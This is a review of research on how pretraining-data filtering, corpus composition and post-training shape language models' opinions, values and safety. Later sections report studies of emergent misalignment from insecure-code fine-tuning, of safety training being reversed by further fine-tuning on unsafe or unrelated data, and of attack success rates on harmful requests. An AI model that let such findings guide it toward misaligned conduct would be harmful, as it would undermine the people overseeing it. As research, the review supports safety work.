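It is harder to say what a quality classifier removes than what a word list removes, because a word list has a stated target. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. School newspapers suit this test because the genre is much the same everywhere and census data describe each school's area.

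Larger schools and schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas got higher scores, but each effect is modest. The average score, which is the classifier's probability that an article is high quality, rises by one percentage point when local home values double, or when the share of adults with degrees rises by 17 points. All the factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools. Public schools also scored slightly higher than comparable private ones, which privilege alone doesn't explain.

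Topic mattered much more. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by 5 points. That penalty could matter for a corpus meant to convey values, since people tend to use those words when they apologise, give advice or explain what they did and why.

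Gururangan and colleagues also compared the filter with other standards of quality. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sources got similar scores. For English exam essays, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's grade did. Pulitzer Prize-winning poems and plays scored lower than fan fiction.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to 10.3 million websites. They used each site's "about" page to find out what its creators do and where they are, then scored another page from the same site with ten quality and language filters. The table shows some of the occupations and roles that did best and worst under four of the quality classifiers. If a classifier ignored occupation, about 10% of each group's pages would be in the top tenth and 10% in the bottom tenth.

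| Reference set | Share of pages in the top tenth | Share of pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books (as for GPT-3) | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37% | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24% |
| Reddit links | Game developers 43%, game designers 39% | Home inspectors 31%, realtors 26% |
| Wikipedia | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33% | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20% |
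| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30% | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24% |

The classifiers seem to measure how closely a page's subject matches the reference set. Reddit users share a lot about games, and Wikipedia has many articles on sopranos and few on home inspections. The Wikipedia classifier also placed about 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma" or "mama" in the bottom tenth. Lucy and colleagues found a small but significant tendency for less prestigious occupations to score lower.

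Some of the results were unexpected. Individuals' pages generally did better than organisations' pages, which tend to be shorter and more repetitive. A widely used set of rules removed unusually few pages by counsellors and psychotherapists. A country's wealth had no significant connection with its scores.

Location mattered more in the language filters. One filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as from one in Northern Europe, even though the study included only sites with mostly English pages. Foreign names can lower the English score a filter gives to English text, and some pages have the same text in two languages. Asian sites still had the lowest English scores after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and page length.

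### More recent audits

These audits cover filters from 2023 or earlier. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, used a crawl from August 2024, though their quality classifiers still followed GPT-3's design. They tracked about 128,000 mentions of people in each of five samples and compared seven filters.

C4's word list removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men, and the quality classifiers did the opposite. The classifiers had a much larger effect because they removed much more. Based on the published removal rates, women's share of the mentions, originally 21.5%, would fall to 21.2% with the word list and rise to 24.7% with a classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit. These figures don't measure who wrote the pages, and they cover only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, a public database.

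Stranisci and Hardmeier also checked whether quality filters removed sentences that the word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. The Reddit-based quality classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones, so the flagged sentences' share of the corpus rose by about a quarter. The Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences and over 90% of the flagged ones. Some flags will have been mistakes, but a developer can't assume that a quality filter also removes abuse.

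Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined four filters for harmful text, including C4's word list. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These figures exclude sentences that all four filters passed, so they aren't the probability that a mention is removed from a corpus. Two students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, so it probably makes the filters look worse than they are on ordinary text.

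Deas and colleagues provide some evidence on newer classifiers. They found that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English. By their counts, the dialect's share is 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, so a document in the dialect was roughly a thirtieth as likely as the average document to pass the educational filter. Song lyrics and imitation slang in advertisements are common in this material, and such a filter has good reason to reject them. But it would probably also give low scores to genuine conversation between speakers of the dialect.

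### What "quality" was measured against

Filtering works very well by developers' own measures. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters and scored them on 22 tasks, on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. Adding their classifier to rule-based cleaning raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2. A larger model trained mainly on their filtered dataset, DCLM-Baseline, performed about as well across 53 tasks as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much computing to train. Users wouldn't want the spam that filters remove put back, and a developer who refused to filter would need far more computing to reach the same skill.

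In the experiments, scores also depended heavily on the reference set. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 41.0 when the classifier filtering their data was trained on instructions and simple explanations, and 35.7 when it was trained on Wikipedia. Keeping only the best-linked fifth of pages gave a worse result than not using that filter. Li and colleagues even found that people's judgements of a page's quality were of limited use in choosing training data, so in practice a high-quality page is one that helps a model score well on benchmarks.

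Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Penedo and colleagues used eight benchmarks, chosen partly because small models gave steady results on them. One contains questions about everyday social situations, but a model can answer these correctly and still behave badly as an assistant. Training on a page where someone explains why they forgave a brother may do little to raise any of these scores.

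Li and colleagues did run some tests more closely related to values. Their model produced toxic text in 7% of cases on a standard test, compared with 9% for two Llama models and a Mistral model. It was worse than all three at recognising toxic comments. Li and colleagues concluded that its biases were similar to those of other models. But the models differ in much besides their filters, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of filtering. They list fairness and safety among the areas for further work.

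The audits can't fill this gap, because none of the six teams trained matching models on filtered and unfiltered text. A suitable experiment would train such a pair, give both models the same post-training, and compare how they behave when being honest or kind has a downside. It would also need a third model, trained on filtered text with the same mix of topics as the unfiltered text, to separate the effect of changing the subject matter from that of removing badly written pages.

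There is reason to expect some effect. Suppose the honest cashier sentences come mostly from advice columns, 20% of which pass the filter, and the dishonest ones mostly from forum anecdotes, 10% of which pass. The honest share would rise from 30% to 46%. If the pass rates were reversed, it would fall to 18%. In both cases, a developer who filtered only to improve exam scores would also have changed how often people in the corpus return the money.

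## How proportions in the corpus become behaviour in the model

A model's output depends on which parts of the corpus the prompt resembles, as well as on how much of each part the corpus contains. So a corpus in which 46% of the cashier sentences are honest does not produce an assistant that is honest 46% of the time. Hardly any user will type the opening of one of those sentences. People ask for advice or paste in a contract, and the model continues from there.

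### The corpus as a mixture

Advice columns, court reports and forum anecdotes are different varieties of language, and a customer with too much change could turn up in any of them. To predict such a corpus well, a model has to infer from the prompt which variety it is in and then continue in kind. In an idealised version of this account, the probability of a continuation is a weighted average over the varieties *v*:

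$$P(\text{continuation}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{v}P(v\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{continuation}\mid v,\text{prompt})$$

The weights come from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a variety has a share *s* of the corpus and its texts contain the prompt with probability *ℓ*, its weight is

$$P(v\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{s_v\,\ell_v}{\sum_{u}s_u\,\ell_u}$$

Suppose advice columns make up 1% of the corpus, and a prompt that opens "My conscience has been bothering me since Tuesday" is 200 times likelier to occur in them than in other texts. Their weight is then

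$$\frac{0.01\times200}{0.01\times200+0.99\times1}=\frac{2}{2.99}\approx67\%$$

Doubling their share of the corpus to 2% raises the weight to 80%.

Now suppose that people return the extra change in 90% of the advice columns and 30% of all other text. If the prompt doesn't indicate the kind of text, the model would assign a 31% probability to the person returning the change. The prompt about a troubled conscience raises that to 70%, and doubling the share of advice columns in the corpus adds only another 8 points.

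The effect of the doubling depends on the prompt. If the prompt fits every variety equally well, the weight of the advice columns goes from 1% to 2%. If the prompt is 20,000 times more likely in an advice column than elsewhere, the weight goes from 99.5% to 99.8%. Upsampling a variety has the largest effect on prompts that leave doubt about which variety they belong to.

Curators could also change the texts themselves. With the same prompt, making people five points more honest in the advice columns would raise the model's honesty by 3.3 points, and curators would have to edit only 1% of the corpus. To get the same increase from the other 99%, they would have to make people there ten points more honest.

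The texts that most affect an assistant's behaviour are those the model draws on when a prompt casts it as an assistant. A million court reports about fraud may have little effect if the model treats them as descriptions of other people, while a small body of text that it treats as a guide to its own role can have a large one. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad conduct that a base model draws on in a given role, and they report in *Alignment Pretraining* that text about AI can shift it.

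Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) similarly argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, an assistant's conduct depends heavily on which characters in the corpus resemble it.

### Where the mixture account fails

Real varieties of language have no sharp borders, and the network uses the same set of numbers to predict all of them, so what it learns from one can affect how it handles another. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that developers fine-tuned, or trained further, only on insecure code, and that then endorsed misogyny and extremist politics. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

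To test how far bad behaviour spreads, Askin and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad answers in one subject and one kind of task, such as medical advice. The behaviour spread more readily to the same task in another subject, such as financial advice, than to a different task in the same subject, such as summarising medical text. Linguists would say it followed register more than topic. This suggests that a curator who sorts a corpus only by subject could miss distinctions that affect the model's behaviour.

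Bayes' rule also assumes that the model has learned each variety perfectly. Izzo found that Pythia's predictions were often poor after strings that occur only once or twice in the corpus, so a model could give a rare variety the right weight and still predict its text badly.

Some prompts don't belong to any variety in the corpus. Before ChatGPT, real conversations with capable AI assistants were very rare, so a model's behaviour in that role had to come from a blend of other material, such as science fiction, interviews and customer service. Counting texts cannot predict that blend. Also, nobody has a list of the varieties in a real corpus with the likelihood of each prompt in each one, so the account is better at explaining results than predicting them.

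### Whose opinions come out

Opinion surveys offer a partial check, because a model's answers can be compared with people's answers to the same questions. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 questions from American polls to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It compared the probability each model gave to each answer with how often people in each of 60 demographic groups chose it.

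Their score depends on how much probability has to move between answers, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the two are identical. If people split evenly between the two ends of a four-point scale and the model puts all its probability on one end, half the probability has to move three steps, and the score is 0.5. The table gives scores for an OpenAI base model and a later model trained with human feedback.

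| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (feedback-trained) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The base model was closest to people with low incomes and moderate views, while the feedback-trained model, text-davinci-003, was closest to richer, more liberal people. The larger change was that text-davinci-003 was further than the base model from every group in the table. It usually gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. Its answers resembled the most common views among liberals and moderates but left out the minority views within those groups.

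The result for base models is hard to interpret because a model that answers almost at random will score best with whichever group is most divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, dealt with this by including a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability, as a baseline. They tested three pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 59 questions about economic opinion. In the test they call emulation, the model answered many times in its own words as a survey participant, and another model sorted the answers into the survey's categories. In the test they call estimation, the model stated what percentage of people would choose each answer. The table shows the average distance from the real survey, so lower is better. The uniform distribution scores 0.582.

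| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.457 | 0.703 | 0.492 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.415 | 0.573 | 0.605 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.443 | 0.643 | 0.460 | 0.347 |

Base models reproduced the spread of opinion better than post-trained models, which were generally better at describing it. Post-training evidently narrows the range of answers a model gives when it responds as one person, without erasing its information about how opinions divide. Base models shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

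Even the base models were far from matching the survey responses. On a stricter measure, which gives no credit for landing near the right answer, they came closer to those responses than a uniform distribution did in only 11 of 21 comparisons. The survey also dates from 2019, and the models were trained on text from several years after that.

### Countries and languages

Models' answers are similarly tilted towards the opinions of some countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from international surveys to one of Anthropic's assistants. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In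 the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

Naming a country in the prompt changed the model's answers, but they did not always match opinion in that country. About 31% of Russians told pollsters that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, almost the same share as Americans. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model gave that answer a probability of 74%. On the mixture account, naming Russia gives more weight to text about Russians, and in a mostly English corpus foreigners will have written much of that text. Durmus and colleagues similarly suspect that the model was trained on too little material from Russia and learned superficial associations instead.

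They also translated the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, but the answers were not closest to those of the people who speak these languages. However, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5, and found that switching from English to a country's own language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score over the eight models rose from 0.812 to 0.837 when the prompt was in Chinese.

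The two results do not directly contradict each other. Liu and colleagues asked models to estimate percentages, while Durmus and colleagues measured the probabilities of the model's own answers. A model could estimate Chinese opinion more accurately when prompted in Chinese without its own answers reflecting that opinion.

Newer models still match some countries better than others. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt, and it did not match China especially well. The training text seems to matter more here than the developer's nationality, although Liu and colleagues did not examine any model's corpus.

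### Political leanings from corpus to model

Changing a model's training text can show where its opinions came from, which comparing the model with a survey cannot. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from news sites and from Reddit, making six corpora of similar size, and continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on each. They then scored the models' responses to the 62 statements of the political compass test, a popular online questionnaire with social and economic scales that each run from −10 to 10.

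The models generally moved in the direction of their new text. RoBERTa had the largest reported shift, moving towards liberal views from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa 1.60 points on the social scale and news text moved it 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to either extreme.

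The leanings also affected practical tasks. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech. The version previously trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0 on hate speech against Black people and 86.9 on hate speech against white people. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit posts scored 89.8 and 85.1. These gaps are small, but a moderation system could repeat them over millions of posts.

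This is good evidence that the content of a corpus can change the opinions a model expresses. It is weaker evidence about proportions, because the models were trained on the partisan text last and on its own, not mixed with other text. The models are also tiny by current standards, and critics of the political compass test say its statements are vague and its scoring is unclear.

For larger models, the evidence is correlational. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training text of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. An automated classifier labelled 3.8% of the sampled documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix as left-leaning and 2.2% as right-leaning. In the example answers used for post-training, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one.

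Ceron and colleagues then compared stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The stance of a corpus on an issue is

$$\frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

where *S* is the number of documents that support the policy and *O* the number that oppose it. They measured the models' stances with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, in 72 versions each. The average correlation between a model's stances and those of its training text was 0.88. For the Olmo 3 base model it was already 0.92.

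This finding is limited evidence of how a corpus shapes a model. The pretraining corpora are so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would probably correlate almost as well with a corpus it had never seen as with its own. Correlation also ignores the strength of stances. If 60% of the documents that take a side support a policy, the corpus has a stance of 0.2, but a model with stances four times as strong on every issue would still correlate perfectly with it. The finding is therefore as consistent with a model that turns modest majorities into firm opinions as with one that copies the corpus's proportions.

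### Models that have read only old text

If a corpus passes on the outlook of its writers, a corpus representative of an earlier period should produce a model with that period's values. Several teams have built models that could test this. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, describes a workshop on such models that they held in Zurich. Their own project is Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models. According to a summary on daily.dev, the team trains them from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-offs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Because the training data excludes later text, the models do not have to simulate ignorance of later events.

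A larger example is *talkie 13b*, a 13-billion-parameter model that talkie-lm trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They also released a modern counterpart with the same architecture and amount of compute. Asking both models the same moral questions would come close to isolating the effect of the period their training text comes from.

So far, interest in models trained on a period's text has mostly been in their knowledge. Willison, a software developer, picks out three research aims from the talkie team's report, which are to test whether such models can predict later events, reinvent later discoveries and learn to program. None of these tests measures values, so the claim that training on a period's text gives a model that period's values remains plausible but untested.

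A test would need a record of what people at the time believed, and systematic opinion polling began only in the 1930s. Researchers could at least put questions from early polls to the Ranke models with cut-offs at 1939 and 1946. They could compare the 1913 model only with other texts, the kind of evidence it learned from.

A cut-off date also sets only the end of the period a corpus covers. A corpus that ends in 1913 can include writing from any earlier date, so Victorian sermons may outweigh the newspapers of 1913. It can include only writing that people have preserved and digitised. At best, a model trained on it would reflect the published opinion of several generations.

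Post-training can reintroduce modern influences. The talkie team taught its model to follow instructions with examples from period etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used a language model as a judge to improve its answers. If the judge is a modern model, its preferences could affect the values expressed in the answers as well as how well they follow instructions. A fair comparison of values would therefore start with the base model.

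### What post-training changes

Post-training on today's assistants uses far less text than pretraining, which raises the question of how deep its effects go. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, which is mathematically equivalent to predicting it. When developers add a little new data, the model's fit to each older dataset gets worse at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

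$$\frac{\text{loss of fit to alignment data}}{\text{loss of fit to pretraining data}}\;\propto\;\frac{|D_{\text{pretraining}}|}{|D_{\text{alignment}}|}$$

Olmo 3's pretraining mix is about 130 times the size of its post-training data. If the proportionality were exact, further training would therefore damage what the model learned in post-training about 130 times as fast as what it learned in pretraining. However, the theorem treats the datasets as one pool, while real training goes through them in order.

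To test for resistance, one of their two predictions, Ji and colleagues saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning. They then trained earlier snapshots to imitate later ones, and later snapshots to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so part of the gap could come from the earlier snapshots' answers being more predictable.

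To test for rebound, they trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on the most safe answers became less safe fastest at first, and then the decline levelled off. In similar tests, rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

The rapid loss is worrying, but it isn't clear that the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour. They were being trained on unsafe answers, and training changes a model more when its predictions are further from the new examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the theory of elasticity, argues that the examples furthest from the aligned model's predictions contribute most to reversion. Further training on harmless text would better test whether pretrained behaviour returns on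 its own.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to show the opposite, that post-training sets a model's values quickly and firmly. Throughout post-training, the researchers repeatedly asked Llama 3 and Qwen3 models 550 questions on 11 contested topics (for example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"). Another model classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

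Most of the change came early in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. One Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, in which 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. The probability that the model would give a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained instead on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset with mostly supportive answers, it became 15 points more supportive, though neither dataset was meant to teach opinions on immigration.

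The next stage, learning from pairs of better and worse answers, usually changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard datasets, in which the two answers tend to differ more in style than in values. When they built pairs whose answers took opposite sides, some training methods shifted the models' stances considerably. Even the standard data had some effect. With one method, it raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

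### Whether the two findings conflict

Bhatia and colleagues measured which values a model expresses after ordinary post-training, while Ji and colleagues measured how easily later training can undo that post-training. These findings are mostly compatible, because fine-tuning could set an assistant's manner within a few hundred steps and still leave it easy to reverse.

On the mixture account, if a base model can already write in a neutral, cautious voice, fine-tuning only has to give that voice more weight, which may not take many examples. The other voices remain in the network, so a few examples of a different kind could bring one of them back.

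In the experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, the values from fine-tuning mostly survived a further stage of training that was not an attack. This is in some tension with a strong reading of elasticity, which implies that any further training should wear those values away. However, two of the three methods they used penalise a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, which would mask a pull towards pretraining. The third has no such penalty and produced the 27-point shift on climate change, but Bhatia and colleagues do not report whether that shift was back towards the base model.

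Neither experiment settles how much of the pretraining corpus's influence remains, because neither varied the corpus's content. Bhatia and colleagues deliberately left pretraining aside, and Ji and colleagues varied only the amount of pretraining data. In Olmo 3, the corpus and the post-training data lean the same way on all eight policy issues that Ceron and colleagues examined, so we cannot tell from the finished model's opinions which dataset mattered more.

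Askin and colleagues pretrained small models on an artificial language where every task has two coherent answers, one arbitrarily called aligned and the other misaligned. They varied the proportions of the two, trained all the models to give the aligned answer, and then fine-tuned them on the misaligned answer in a single task and subject. On a hard task, a larger misaligned share in pretraining made the misaligned answers spread more widely after fine-tuning. The language has no moral content, and the models are about the size of GPT-2. But if the result carries over to real text, two assistants could behave equally well after post-training, yet one could behave worse than the other after further training because of its pretraining corpus.

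## What happens when harmful text is removed or relabelled

If misaligned text in pretraining can make a model easier to corrupt later, the obvious remedy is to remove that text from the corpus. Several teams have tried this with real text, but they wanted to reduce different things, which is why their results look contradictory.

One aim of removing or relabelling harmful text is to make a model's output less toxic, with fewer insults, slurs and threats. Researchers usually measure this with an automated rater that scores what the model writes. Another aim is to reduce the model's dangerous knowledge, such as facts about what makes a virus spread more easily, which they usually test with exam questions. A third is to improve its disposition, meaning what it tends to do when it could act well or badly. They usually measure this by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests the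 model goes along with, often after someone has tried to undo its safety training.

Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. A polite model may know a lot about pathogens, and a model that swears may still refuse to help with fraud. The cashier sentences contain no slurs or dangerous facts, so a filter for either would leave them all in the corpus.

### Toxic text

Early research found that detoxifying a model has drawbacks. Later researchers cite *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl et al., 2021) for evidence that filtering can lower the quality of a dataset and that moderation tools have cultural biases. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) found that detoxification methods applied after pretraining made models worse at understanding and continuing African American English, because the methods often treated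 the dialect itself as toxic.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* that, when selecting a pretraining corpus, developers may have to choose between a model that recognises toxic text well and one that writes less of it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of the choice of corpus but did not eliminate them.

Labelling lets developers keep harmful text without endorsing it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), using models of about 100 million parameters. In their method, conditional training, a scoring model rates the training text, each passage is tagged as good or bad, and the developer later asks the model for text with the good tag. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), reports that conditional training did better than four alternatives on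 both skill and alignment, with two exceptions. Filtering did better on a coding test, and a method that penalises the model for predicting bad text held up better when testers tried to provoke toxic answers.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. Their reasoning starts from the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap. For a concept *i* with direction *v*, scaled to length 1, they measure the overlap as

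$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

which is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If toxicity overlaps heavily with some innocent concept, pushing the model away from toxicity damages that concept too. Li and colleagues suspected that concepts which are rare in the corpus get the most crowded directions. They tested this in a tiny network that had to fit 12 artificial features into four dimensions, where the average overlap cannot fall below 0.43. Common features ended up at about 0.8. Rare features overlapped more, and the overlap fell towards 0.8 as the researchers gave them more data.

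For the main experiment, they trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, the corpus with the "bad" words filter. They kept the amount of C4 fixed and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to a quarter of the corpus. They then tried several ways of detoxifying each model, including steering, which shifts 30 of the model's internal components away from toxicity as it generates text. The table gives toxicity on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text, which rises as the model loses general ability.

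| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Learning from pairs of answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
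| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data is more toxic than the clean model, which was trained without it, as next-token prediction would suggest. After any of the treatments, the 4chan model is less toxic than the clean one. The last row exaggerates this advantage, because strong steering did much more damage to the 4chan model's general ability. It is fairer to compare weak steering of the 4chan model with strong steering of the clean one. The 4chan model is still less toxic in that comparison, and its loss is far lower.

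Adding 4chan text to the corpus reduces toxicity only up to a point. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan made up 10% of the corpus. With learning from pairs, toxicity rose from 26.9 at 15% to 29.3 at 20%, still well below the clean model's 38.9. Li and colleagues expect the best proportion to differ between models and advise developers to find it by experiment.

Classifiers that read the models' internal activity offer some support for the explanation. On average, they distinguished toxic from harmless text about one percentage point better in the model with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. That gain is small, but the 25% model also had more components that were very good at the task, and steering uses only the best ones. The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. Under strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests to the model with 10%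 4chan data and 46% to the clean model, a gap that could well be due to chance.

The design leaves other explanations open. The models with more 4chan text also trained on more text in total. 4chan posts are short, informal arguments, a register that is rare in C4, so some of the benefit might come from the register rather than the abuse. A control with the same amount of civil forum discussion would help separate the effects of register and abuse. If the original explanation is right, though, it resembles Biber's case for oversampling rare registers.

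### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to shape models' dispositions. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, mostly on educational web pages, which they scored for harm from 0 to 5. A Llama model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks. It turned the worst pages into dialogues in which someone asks for harmful help and gets a polite refusal with reasons, and then turned the dialogues into articles on ethics. In one example, the caption of a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation between a child and a parent about racism.

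After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The differences appeared after the team fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics, which is unrelated to safety but tends to weaken the effects of safety training.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
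| Safe pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and a modified way of choosing words | 8.4% |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly worse than keeping them all. Maini and colleagues think that a model trained without harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. The articles on ethics lowered the rate by 5.1 points, less than the refusal dialogues (8.5) or the rewritten pages (10.2, compared with safe pages alone), although Maini and colleagues describe the articles as the largest gain. The order also matters, because the articles were added last, when there was less left to improve.

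The refusal dialogues closely resemble the test, which measures how often the model complies with harmful requests. A lower rate may therefore reflect practice at refusing rather than a generally better disposition. Nobody checked whether these models were more honest, for example.

The team inserted the warning tags at random points in harmful text, at about 5% of positions. The modified decoding method, SafeBeam, compares several continuations at each step and drops the half most likely to be followed by a tag. Attacks succeeded about 30% of the time when the team introduced the tags only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when the model had seen them throughout pretraining. This is some of the better evidence that pretraining can teach a distinction that survives later training.

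Rewriting makes text less faithful to the original, which none of these figures measure. A historian's model should probably know how people in 1920 captioned such a postcard, but the conversation that replaced it was generated by a Llama model imitating a parent. Maini and colleagues used the same small model to produce 100 billion tokens of rewritten text in a dozen styles. The rewritten pages may preserve the facts, but they are no longer evidence of how people write about those facts.

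In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of model on 600 billion tokens. They started with only safe pages and added the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens, or not at all. With ordinary decoding, the base models that got these additions at 20% or 60% complied with harmful requests least often, and the model trained only on safe pages did so most often. After mathematics training, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means.

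None of the schedules obviously harmed general ability. Average benchmark scores ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the model that got the treatment from the beginning scored highest. Models whose treatment started early were also slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

The effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate, because a model that starts on treated text 60% of the way through training has only 240 billion tokens left. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of treatment, so quantity alone cannot explain the results. They suggest that a model benefits from learning ordinary language first, but they did not test this. An experiment that gave every model the same quantity of treated text at different points in training would be more convincing.

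### Teaching a model to check its own text

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, added safety comments to the pretraining text without changing the original words. They split each page into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier added the verdict "Safe" or "Unsafe" after each one. An unsafe verdict also ended the document, so the model learned to stop there. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of this text and kept the same format in post-training.

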